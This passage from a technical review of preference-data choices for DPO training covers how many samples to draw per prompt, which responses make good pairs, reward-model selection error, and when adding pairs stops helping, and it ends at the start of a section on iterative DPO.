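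The choice of tests also matters. AlpacaEval 2 provided about a third of Geng and colleagues' average gain with their best pair. Curci and colleagues did not use that test, but they did use IFEval, where their judged pool had some of its largest advantages. Olmo 3 Think got worse at IFEval after DPO on fixed pairs, but Tülu 3's starting model improved from 71.3 to 78.6 with the Qwen 2.5 pair, so fixed pairs do not always harm instruction-following.

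The effect of the labels remains the hardest to settle. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels made little difference to their best fixed pair, but those responses may already have contained fewer misleading differences. Curci and colleagues did not have a judge relabel their fixed pairs. Relabelling them would show whether better labels can make up for a poor pair of generators or whether the responses have to change.

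## What more samples per prompt add when one model writes them all

When one model writes every response, a developer can sample five or 200 responses per prompt and still end up with one pair. The extra samples help only if they lead to a better pair.

### Best-and-worst selection

In the usual procedure, the base model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model or judge scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Wang and colleagues followed this procedure for their single-model datasets. *SimPO* used five samples per prompt. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a version with four, in which a judge gave most responses a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Such scores can tie, so the developers picked one chosen response from those with the top score and up to two rejected responses from those with the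 bottom score. To limit length bias, they also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Large samples are expensive. For UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts, five samples each come to 300,000 responses and 200 each come to 12 million.

Extra samples also bring rare kinds of response into the dataset only when the reward model scores them unusually high or low. If the base model writes a certain kind of response 4% of the time, a set of 200 will almost certainly include one, but the preference pair keeps only the best and worst responses. If the reward model's scores don't depend on the kind of response, those two are effectively random draws, and the chance that they contrast this kind with another is 7.7% however many samples are drawn.

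### Why each extra sample adds less

If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five samples lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.75. Taking forty times as many samples raises the chosen response's expected score by about 1.6 standard deviations. Doubling the number to 400 adds only about 0.2 more. Whatever the distribution, a new sample beats all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is one in six after five samples and one in 201 after 200.

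The worst response moves down in the same way, so the expected gap between best and worst grows from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations. If the base model's responses to a prompt are nearly alike, even 5.5 standard deviations may be a small difference in quality.

### How selection picks up the reward model's errors

A reward model's score combines a response's true quality with some error, so picking the highest-scoring response favours responses with large positive errors. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) notes that this kind of mistake becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

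Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of five responses then scores about 1.6 above average, of which 0.8 is quality and 0.8 is error. The highest-scoring of 200 scores about 3.9 above average. It is a better response, but its score overstates its quality by about 1.9 rather than 0.8. The lowest-scoring response likewise tends to be one that the reward model underrates.

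With normal errors, more sampling keeps raising true quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that this can fail when large errors are more common. Suppose a response scores 10 above average. Its quality might be average and its error 10, or its quality might be 2 above average and its error 8. The relative likelihood of the two errors determines how much the score reveals:

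- With normal errors, an error of 8 is about 66 million times as likely as one of 10, so the high score is strong evidence of quality.
- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls more slowly, the ratio is about 7 however extreme the score. The true quality of the selected response rises and then levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ratio is about 2.4 and falls towards 1 at higher scores. An extreme score eventually reveals almost nothing, and the selected response is no better than average.

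Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than a random pick if the reward model's errors vary most on bad responses, because those responses then get most of the extreme scores.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs. The selected output's true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10 as selection converges on one of these poor outputs. When the reward model instead overrates an output that the base model already writes often, true reward falls from the start.

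Real reward models do better than this, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. All six failures were on a Python programming test. On that test, accuracy with one reward model peaked when it chose between two samples and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, picking a response at random was more accurate than selecting by score from any number of samples. On two mathematics tests with 256 answers per problem, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount as long as the reward model was given both the question and the answer.

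A better reward model can also improve results more than extra samples do. *SimPO* reports significantly better results after switching to a stronger reward model to rank its generated responses.

### DPO with up to 400 samples per prompt

Gui and colleagues studied selection without training on the result. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether sampling more answers per prompt improves DPO. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and two pretrained models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they first trained with SFT. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.8, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The researchers then trained each model on pairs of its own best and worst answers to each prompt.

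Going from two samples to five raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, by between 1 and 13 percentage points. Going from five to 200 brought no lasting improvement. The pretrained Llama's results fluctuated, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining. The most detailed results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before training:

| Samples per prompt | Expected distance of best and worst from the mean, in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate |
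|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0% |

The distances are calculated on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The small rise from five to 20 samples may be chance, but the later fall is larger and persists across three sample sizes.

### Twenty-one kinds of pair

To find out which response was at fault, Xiao and colleagues replaced the extremes with other positions in the score distribution. For each prompt, they took 200 samples and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always the chosen one. They trained each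 of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 models.

In most cases, the best pairing used a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected response two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs reached a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the usual method using five samples and 5 points higher than with the same method using 200. Pairs with similar scores improved the model much less. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above, the win rate was 34.63%. None of the 84 models did worse than its starting model.

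Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, which separates the effects of the two responses:

| Rejected response | Highest-scoring response chosen | Response 2 standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
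| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

Most of the problem comes from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Replacing it with a response that scores two standard deviations below the mean raises the win rate by 7 points, even with the highest-scoring response still chosen. Changing only the rejected response fixed the problem, so overrated chosen responses are not its main cause.

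Xiao and colleagues call it crucial that the rejected response score two standard deviations below the mean, but when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, a rejected response with an average score worked almost as well. It is safer to conclude that the rejected response should be clearly worse than the chosen one, but not the worst of hundreds.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting, because the best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show mathematically that the loss saturates as the gap between the scores widens. But the DPO loss contains the policy's implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, so a wide gap in scores does not by itself weaken the training signal. A more likely explanation is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often flawed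 in an obvious way, such as breaking off or repeating itself. The policy could then separate the pair quickly without learning much about what makes an ordinary answer better. This is a guess, because they do not describe what the lowest-scoring responses looked like.

### The best of n against the worst of five

The remedy in *Finding the Sweet Spot* is to choose the best of all n samples but reject the worst of a random five. As n grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about the same.

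Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. The approximation is loose, because the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and is more than two below in only about 11% of cases. Judging by the table, this hardly matters, because the worst of five usually scores in the range where rejected responses work well, and when the five are drawn from a pool of 200, it is the pool's lowest-scoring response only 2.5% of the time.

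With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, but the gains shrank, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200. Its results also rose and then levelled off with a different reward model.

Drawing more samples per prompt brings modest gains for the extra computation. In the best published comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1% with 400 samples. Ordinary DPO with five samples reached 45.2% in Xiao and colleagues' runs but 48.2% in the *SimPO* paper, so eighty times as many samples raised the win rate by between 1 and 4 points. SimPO's loss reached 53.7% with five samples, although the 400-sample DPO model had a higher uncorrected win rate. For models trained with this rule, going from five samples to 200 changed the score from 76.9% to 77.3% on a school mathematics test and from 40.6% to 39.7% on TruthfulQA.

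Extra samples did not help with difficult prompts either. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) called a prompt difficult if the model's responses to it had a low average reward. When training the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, they took the chosen response for the hardest prompts from 20 samples instead of five. The win rate fell from 34.4% to 33.6% in one version and 33.2% in another. They conclude that the model's ability sets the limit on such prompts. A reward model that is less reliable on hard prompts could also explain the results, but they did not test this.

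### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. It concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the quality of the rejected one.

Its theoretical argument starts from the ideal policy, which depends on the ratio of a response's frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of response that almost never appear among the chosen ones, the ratio for those kinds is close to zero in both cases, so the two sets lead to nearly the same policy. Making bad rejected responses worse therefore changes little. The rejected distribution still matters a great deal where chosen and rejected responses overlap, and the paper acknowledges that DPO has nothing to learn from if the two distributions are the same.

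For the experiments, the researchers trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on prompts with five responses each. The responses came from several models, and a reward model sorted them into tiers from best to worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rates, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| Tier of the response that varied | Best response always chosen, rejected one varied | Worst response always rejected, chosen one varied |
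|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Varying the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected one. The average reward of the rejected responses varied by 5.3 between tiers, and that of the chosen responses by 4.0, so a narrower range does not explain the rejected responses' smaller effect. In a further test, swapping in worse rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, so most of the benefit in this dataset was available without any rejected responses.

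The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Xiao and colleagues kept the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and found that raising the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean to the mean changed the win rate by less than 1 point. The win rate fell sharply only when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the lowest of several hundred. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested neither extreme, because its worst response was the worst of five. It also cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst.

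Another difference is that several models wrote the chosen responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, so those responses could show the policy things it did not already do, and imitating them helped on its own. When the model being trained writes every response, even the best is one it could already produce, so the contrast with the rejected response probably accounts for more of what it learns. Better chosen responses also seem to stop helping at some point. With 400 samples per prompt and the rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, choosing the highest-scoring response worked no better than choosing one two standard deviations above the mean.

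*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary responses can serve as rejected ones. If the chosen responses are plain samples from the reference model, the rejected responses that would lead DPO exactly to a given target policy follow a distribution proportional to

ref(y | x) × ( ref(y | x) / target(y | x) )^beta

With beta at 0.1, a response that the target policy makes ten times as likely should be roughly four fifths as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones. The ideal rejected responses are therefore mostly ordinary samples, with slightly more of the responses that the target policy makes less likely. Best-of-n selection breaks the assumption about chosen responses, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

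Properties of a rejected response other than its score also matter. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen programs, which passed their tests, while every rejected program failed at least one test. With the same chosen programs, the 14B model's share of correct answers was 59.7% when the rejected programs came from the original 14B model and 63.3% when they came from a 1B Llama model. For the larger models, using gibberish of equal length as the rejected responses gave little improvement over SFT on the chosen programs alone. This fits the idea that models learn little from rejected responses that are obviously broken.

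In another experiment, Cai and colleagues had a single model write eight wrong programs per prompt, then used each program's probability under the reference model to choose which one to use as the rejected response. They kept only prompts where the alternatives passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5B generator, favouring less likely programs as the rejected response led to 63.1% correct answers, compared with 61.9% when favouring more likely ones. Extra samples could therefore help by letting developers choose among equally bad responses.

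This result seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, in which training a model against an already unlikely response shifts probability towards its most likely output. The shift may have done no harm here because the models had just had SFT on correct programs, so their most likely output was often good. A model without that SFT might respond differently.

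## When adding more preference pairs stops helping

Sampling more responses per prompt can improve the preference pairs without increasing their number. A developer can also add more pairs, but each extra pair usually helps less, and beyond some point extra training can make the model worse.

### A floor plus a sampling error

A simple model divides the trained model's error into two parts:

error = floor + c / √n

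Here n is the number of pairs and c is a constant. The second term is the sampling error, which arises because a small dataset contains a chance selection of prompts, responses and labels. It shrinks like the uncertainty of an opinion poll. If half a population prefers one answer, a poll of 100 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Polling 10,000 people, a hundred times as many, reduces the error only tenfold, to 0.5 points.

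The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited pairs of the same kind. It comes from responses the generators never produce, labels that are wrong in a consistent direction, and shortcuts such as treating length as a sign of quality.

Suppose the floor is 10 and the sampling error is 20 at 1,000 pairs. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Pairs | Floor | Sampling error | Total error |
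|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 64,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 256,000 | 10 | 1.25 | 11.25 |

The first 15,000 extra pairs halve the error, but the last 192,000 reduce it by only a tenth. At 64,000 pairs, lowering the error floor from 10 to 8 would reduce the error more than quadrupling the dataset would.

Missing responses add to the error floor, while rare ones add to the sampling error and so require more pairs. In the earlier example, only 7.7% of pairs contrast a religious reply with another kind, so learning about that difference takes about 13 times as many pairs as learning about one that appears in every pair.

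More preference pairs can compensate for accidental labelling errors, but not for a consistent bias. Suppose labellers pick the wrong response by accident in a fifth of pairs. A response that should win 90% of the time then wins 74% of the time, so the preference looks weaker but still favours the right response. For two responses of nearly equal quality, detecting the preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many pairs as it would without errors, where f is the share of accidental errors. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the data used to align models with human preferences is noisy. If labellers instead favour the longer response whether or not it is better, the errors do not average out, and adding more pairs reinforces the model's preference for length.

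The formula assumes that extra pairs never do harm. Experiments with DPO show that this is often false.

### New prompts and extra pairs per prompt

A dataset can grow through new prompts or through more pairs for the prompts it already has. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports experiments with both. In the first, every prompt was unique, and scores on several tests rose noticeably as the share of the dataset used for training increased from 5% to 100%. The second kept 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts fixed and added pairs with different responses, which enlarged the dataset to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs. Training on the largest version gave about the same average score as training on the smallest. Scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, on GSM8K and on DROP, a test of reading comprehension.

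The largest version had about six pairs per prompt, the number that four responses can form. Under a single reward scale, only three of the six reward differences are independent. If responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the differences between neighbours are 1, 2 and 1. The other three differences are sums of these, such as 4 between A and D.

Comparing all six pairs of four responses can still reduce noise if labellers judge each pair separately. If the labels are equally reliable, using all six would roughly halve the variance of each estimated difference compared with using a single label. But in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response and the labels are derived from those scores. The six labels therefore add no information to the scores, and one wrong score can affect three pairs.

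At the start of DPO training, most of the combined update from a prompt's six pairs repeats the update from the pair of best and worst responses alone. Every pair has a weight of one half at that point, so the six updates add up. The best response is chosen three times, the second-best is chosen twice and rejected once, the third is chosen once and rejected twice, and the worst is rejected three times. Their net contributions to the update are therefore in the ratio +3, +1, −1 and −3.

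New prompts can lower the error floor as well as the sampling error, because they bring in subjects and tasks that the dataset lacked. They do not necessarily change how the generating models tend to write. Tülu 3's result does not show how much extra pairs would help with a single base model, because several models wrote the UltraFeedback responses. Extra pairs would probably help less in that case, because samples from one model tend to be more alike.

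Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tried a similar expansion on a tiny scale. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Shakespeare's text was always the chosen response, and the model wrote the rejected ones. They measured quality by the character overlap between new continuations and the originals.

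With one pair for each of 65 sonnets, DPO raised the score by 0.28 over SFT, which is about the standard deviation between repeated samplings of the SFT model. When Feng and Yang kept five rejected continuations per sonnet, making 325 pairs, no stage of DPO training beat the starting model. The larger dataset also meant five times as many training steps per pass. The extra steps cannot fully explain the result, because one pass over the 325 pairs took about 41 steps, and the smaller dataset gave its best result after about 36. Reusing the same 65 chosen texts may have encouraged the model to memorise them. The experiment was small and used an automatic measure of overlap, so it provides little evidence about current models.

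*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives another example at a more realistic size, with extra pairs obtained by sampling more responses. Models trained with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs scored 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% on a measure of how many constraints they satisfied. The paper's method, which reverses any constraint in the prompt that the chosen response failed to meet, reached 83.5% with 5,000 pairs. In that experiment, making the chosen response fit its prompt helped more than using four times as many ordinary pairs.

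### Dataset size as a setting to tune

While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more pairs could make results worse even when the pairs came with new prompts. They trained on increasing numbers of their fixed pairs from two Qwen3 models. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, rose until the training set reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either did not help or lowered the scores. Scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had not levelled off when the other two began to drop. Early experiments with GPT-judged pairs showed similar trends.

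Response length may explain part of the difference between tests. In a fifth of the unfiltered fixed pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such data write longer answers, and Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores increase with response length. Adding pairs may therefore have kept raising AIME scores partly by making answers longer, but the experiment did not separate this effect from any improvement in reasoning.

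The developers therefore tune dataset size along with the learning rate, which also controls how far training moves the model. They train with different combinations of the two and keep the version that does best on their development tests. The dataset for the 7B Instruct model contains about 260,000 pairs of several kinds, so 100,000 is not a general limit.

In the Olmo 3 comparison, the numbers of prompts and training steps grew along with the number of pairs. The decline could come from too much training rather than from a problem with the later pairs. Comparing one pass over 100,000 pairs with two passes over 50,000 would separate the two explanations, because both runs would have the same number of steps.

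In Tülu 3's length-normalised DPO runs, three passes through the same data gave a lower score than one pass, which is some evidence about the effect of training length alone.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

In over-optimisation, a model keeps improving on its training objective while the quality of its responses falls. This can happen in DPO because the implicit reward is only an estimate of quality from a limited set of labels.

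In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related loss at different values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. With a weak KL constraint (a low beta), win rates could peak only about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data.

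One likely cause of a decline during the first pass through the data is that training shifts probability towards responses outside the dataset, where the loss does not measure the resulting harm. Repetition cannot explain such a decline, because no pair has been used twice.

DPO's weighting of pairs may add to the problem, because training increasingly concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders differently from the labeller. A pair with an implicit reward margin of −2.9 has about 18 times the weight of one with a margin of +2.9. Some of the heavily weighted pairs are useful for training, but others have wrong labels or depend on differences that the model cannot detect.

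Training loss does not show when a model's answers start getting worse, as Xiao and colleagues showed with best-and-worst pairs. Developers therefore have to test the model on separate tasks during training and stop when its answers get worse.

Anyone adding preference pairs also has to test for side effects, which can keep growing after the intended benefit has levelled off. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 20% and 100% of a dataset meant to make it resist misleading arguments. As the data increased, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure soon stopped falling. But the share of wrong answers that it gave up when offered a valid correction kept falling substantially, so the extra data mainly made it less likely to accept valid corrections. The paper also built a dataset that taught the model both to resist misleading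 arguments and to accept valid corrections.

### Smaller datasets that outperform larger ones

If the floor accounts for most of the error, improving the pairs should help more than adding similar ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building the UltraMix dataset from five public ones. The largest source was TuluDPO, the preference data for Tülu 3.

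A language model rated every prompt for quality and difficulty and classified it by task type. A separate reward model scored the responses. In four of the five source datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some disagreements were probably mistakes by the reward model, and others involved two nearly equal responses.

The first version of UltraMix kept pairs with good prompts, a high-scoring chosen response and an order that the reward model agreed with. It had 170,000 pairs. This selection left too few examples of some tasks, so the researchers added 17,000 pairs, particularly in mathematics and code, and then 3,000 that involved reasoning or requests for information. The averages on 14 tests were as follows:

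| Preference data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version of UltraMix outperformed TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, although it was 30% smaller. The researchers trained seven of the models for one pass over the data and the eighth for two, so a run on UltraMix had about 30% fewer steps than one on TuluDPO. Shorter training might explain part of the advantage over TuluDPO, but it cannot explain why the final version also beat the first version, which was smaller.

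The last addition is hard to interpret. Adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 raised the Llama model's average by 0.68 points, a large effect for 1.6% more data. The reported shares of information-seeking prompts also imply that the number of pairs with such prompts rose by about 11,000, so the two versions must differ by more than the 3,000 added pairs.

A simpler comparison removed only the pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order from their labels. This raised the average for all five source datasets and for both models in the table, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. TuluDPO improved by 0.98 points for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. Removing pairs also shortened training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from cleaner labels.

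No single filter produced a better mixture from all five datasets. With the Llama model, filtering only by preference order gave 51.74 and filtering only by prompt quality gave 53.29, both below TuluDPO's 53.96. Selecting by quality and task without the preference filter gave 52.86. Task balance seems to matter as much as the accuracy of individual labels. The generators also varied in Djuhera and colleagues' work, since each source dataset had its own.

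*AIR* (2025) avoids the problem of unequal training length by keeping every dataset at 14,000 pairs. Starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, its researchers changed one part of the dataset after another:

- The judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two at once.
- Pairs had a moderate difference in score and high scores overall, and combined on-policy with off-policy responses.
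- Prompts were limited to those with a low variance in response scores.

Together, these changes raised average performance by 5.3 points without adding more pairs. The new scoring method contributed 1.8 points and higher-scoring responses another 1.6. Because the generators and prompts both changed, the result shows how much the composition of a fixed-size dataset can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of any one model.

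Olmo 3 reports a similar result. A 7B model averaged 51.9 on nine tests before DPO and 55.4 after training on the first version of the updated judged data. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the fixed pairs raised it to 60.4, compared with 57.6 for the fixed pairs alone. About two thirds of that last gain came from a single test, BIG-Bench Hard, so the benefit was less general than it appears from the average.

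### Selecting pairs by difficulty

Over-optimisation suggests that some pairs may do harm even if their labels are right. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that pairs can be too difficult for the model being trained. They first recorded when each held-out pair became "learned", meaning that its implicit reward margin rose above 0.4 and stayed there. Pairs were learned in a similar order across runs with different random seeds and training samples, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property.

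Tracking every pair throughout training takes a lot of computation, so they used a measure that takes less. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half and measured its DPO loss on the other. They did this three times with different splits and averaged the losses for each pair. A high loss means a model trained on similar data still fails to order the pair correctly. Ranking pairs by this loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number of steps needed to learn them, with correlations of about 0.93.

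On UltraFeedback, training only on the easiest half of the pairs gave better results than training on all of them, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points, according to a reward model that compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The order of training mattered much less than leaving the difficult pairs out. In the final tests on AlpacaEval 2, Gao and colleagues reported these results:

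| Model after SFT | DPO on all pairs, length-controlled | Easiest half, length-controlled | DPO on all pairs, uncorrected | Easiest half, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |

The figures for ordinary DPO come from the *SimPO* paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap. The uncorrected scores rose more than the length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

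They argue that the difficult pairs are not simply mislabelled. Correcting UltraFeedback's labels with a reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by less than 1 point. In another dataset, reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline. The reversal test rules out that most of the difficult labels were backwards. But if about half were wrong, reversing them all would leave about half wrong, so the test cannot exclude labels that are little better than random.

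Larger models could learn from more of the difficult pairs. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. The best number of pairs therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. Gao and colleagues estimated these shares by fitting a curve to ten runs per model, so the exact percentages are less certain than the upward trend.

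Selecting pairs this way saves no computation the first time, because training six models on half the data each takes as much computation as three passes over the full dataset. Using a 3B model to choose pairs for a 7B model would require less computation, but it gave somewhat worse results than using the 7B model's own losses.

### Selecting pairs by their effect on other examples

Another method estimates what a training step on one pair would do to the model's performance on separate validation pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used a simplified influence function:

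influence = ⟨average gradient of the validation loss, gradient of the pair's loss⟩

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A small training step on that pair should then also reduce the validation loss. If the inner product is negative, the step should increase the validation loss.

To see which pairs were useful, the researchers trained two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They split the pairs into thirds by influence, continued training on each third and measured the results on 300 other pairs. Pairs with the lowest influence made the model worse at ordering the test pairs. Those with the highest influence widened the average margin, but the test loss eventually rose because the model became overconfident about some pairs and worse on many others. The middle third steadily improved both the average margin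 and the test loss.

Each third contained the same number of pairs, so this experiment separates the value of pairs from their number better than comparing a full dataset with a subset does, although the prompts still differed between thirds. Zhang and colleagues also found that the same pair can help one model and harm another, so a dataset filtered once for general use may suit some models poorly.

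Calculating exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1B model. A faster substitute took about 5 minutes. It combines each pair's implicit reward margin with the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the validation pairs. Across several model families, selecting 50% to 64% of the data with this method improved win rates by an average of 13.58% compared with using all the data.

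Both selection methods identify some of the hardest pairs as harmful, but they differ on the easiest. Gao and colleagues keep the easiest pairs, while the influence experiment suggests leaving out pairs at both extremes. DPO gives easy pairs little weight once the model has learned them, so keeping them may do little harm in a short run. The influence experiment continued training on each group separately, which made overfitting more likely to appear.

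### Which factors the experiments held fixed

The experiments changed different things along with the number of pairs, so their best dataset sizes are not directly comparable:

| Comparison | Generators | Prompts | Training steps | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, more unique prompts | pool of models | increased | not isolated | same |
| *Tulu 3*, more pairs per prompt | pool of models | same 64,000 | not isolated | same |
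| Ettinger and colleagues, more fixed pairs | same two models | increased | increased | same |
| Feng and Yang, 65 or 325 pairs | Shakespeare and one model | same 65 | five times as many per pass | same |
| Djuhera and colleagues, UltraMix or TuluDPO | different mixtures | different | about 30% fewer | same in each comparison |
| *AIR*, better pairs | changed | changed | same | same |
| Gao and colleagues, easiest half or all pairs | UltraFeedback pool | half as many | half as many | same in each comparison |
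| Zhang and colleagues, thirds by influence | UltraFeedback pool | different | same per pass | same in each comparison |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a single base model. Feng and Yang came closest, but their model wrote only the rejected responses. A direct test would have one model write both responses in every pair, then vary the number of pairs while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Repeating the test with two models writing responses to the same prompts would show whether the second model lowers the floor or only reduces the number of pairs needed to reach it.

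The simple error model suggests that the point at which more pairs stop helping depends on the task. On mathematics problems that a base model solves only some of the time, more prompts should keep providing useful contrasts. On questions about values, the error may reach its floor with far fewer pairs. Two Olmo 3 scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, but two very different models wrote those pairs, so the peaks don't show when pairs from a single base model would stop helping.

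### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

Reward models can use far larger datasets than those in the DPO experiments above. A reward model only has to score existing responses. An error in its training does not directly change what a language model writes, although a policy trained on its scores may exploit that error.

*WorldPM* (2025), from a team that included researchers at Alibaba, trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from public forums. Many people wrote the responses, and users' votes determined which were preferred. The models got steadily better at detecting deliberately misleading answers as data and model size increased. On questions with objective answers, mainly the larger models improved. On subjective preferences, neither more data nor a larger model consistently improved performance.

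The floor model predicts roughly this pattern. More examples can teach a model to recognise errors that people largely agree on. They help less if people want different things or if the test rewards a particular style, because the forum votes and the test may then measure different preferences. The larger models could also learn things from the data that the smaller ones could not, so the floor depends on the model as well as the dataset.

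*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs selected from a collection of 40 million. People verified a smaller set of labels, and language models extended those judgements to the rest. Adding carefully selected pairs kept improving the results, while adding raw pairs helped little. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs, or 1.8% of an earlier 16-million-pair version of the collection, outperformed the best previous reward models with 70 billion parameters.

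## What happens when new pairs are sampled from the model as it trains

A fixed dataset becomes less on-policy as DPO changes the model. The usual remedy is to sample new responses from the updated model, have a labeller compare them, and continue training on the new pairs.

### One round of iterative DPO

A round of iterative DPO has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
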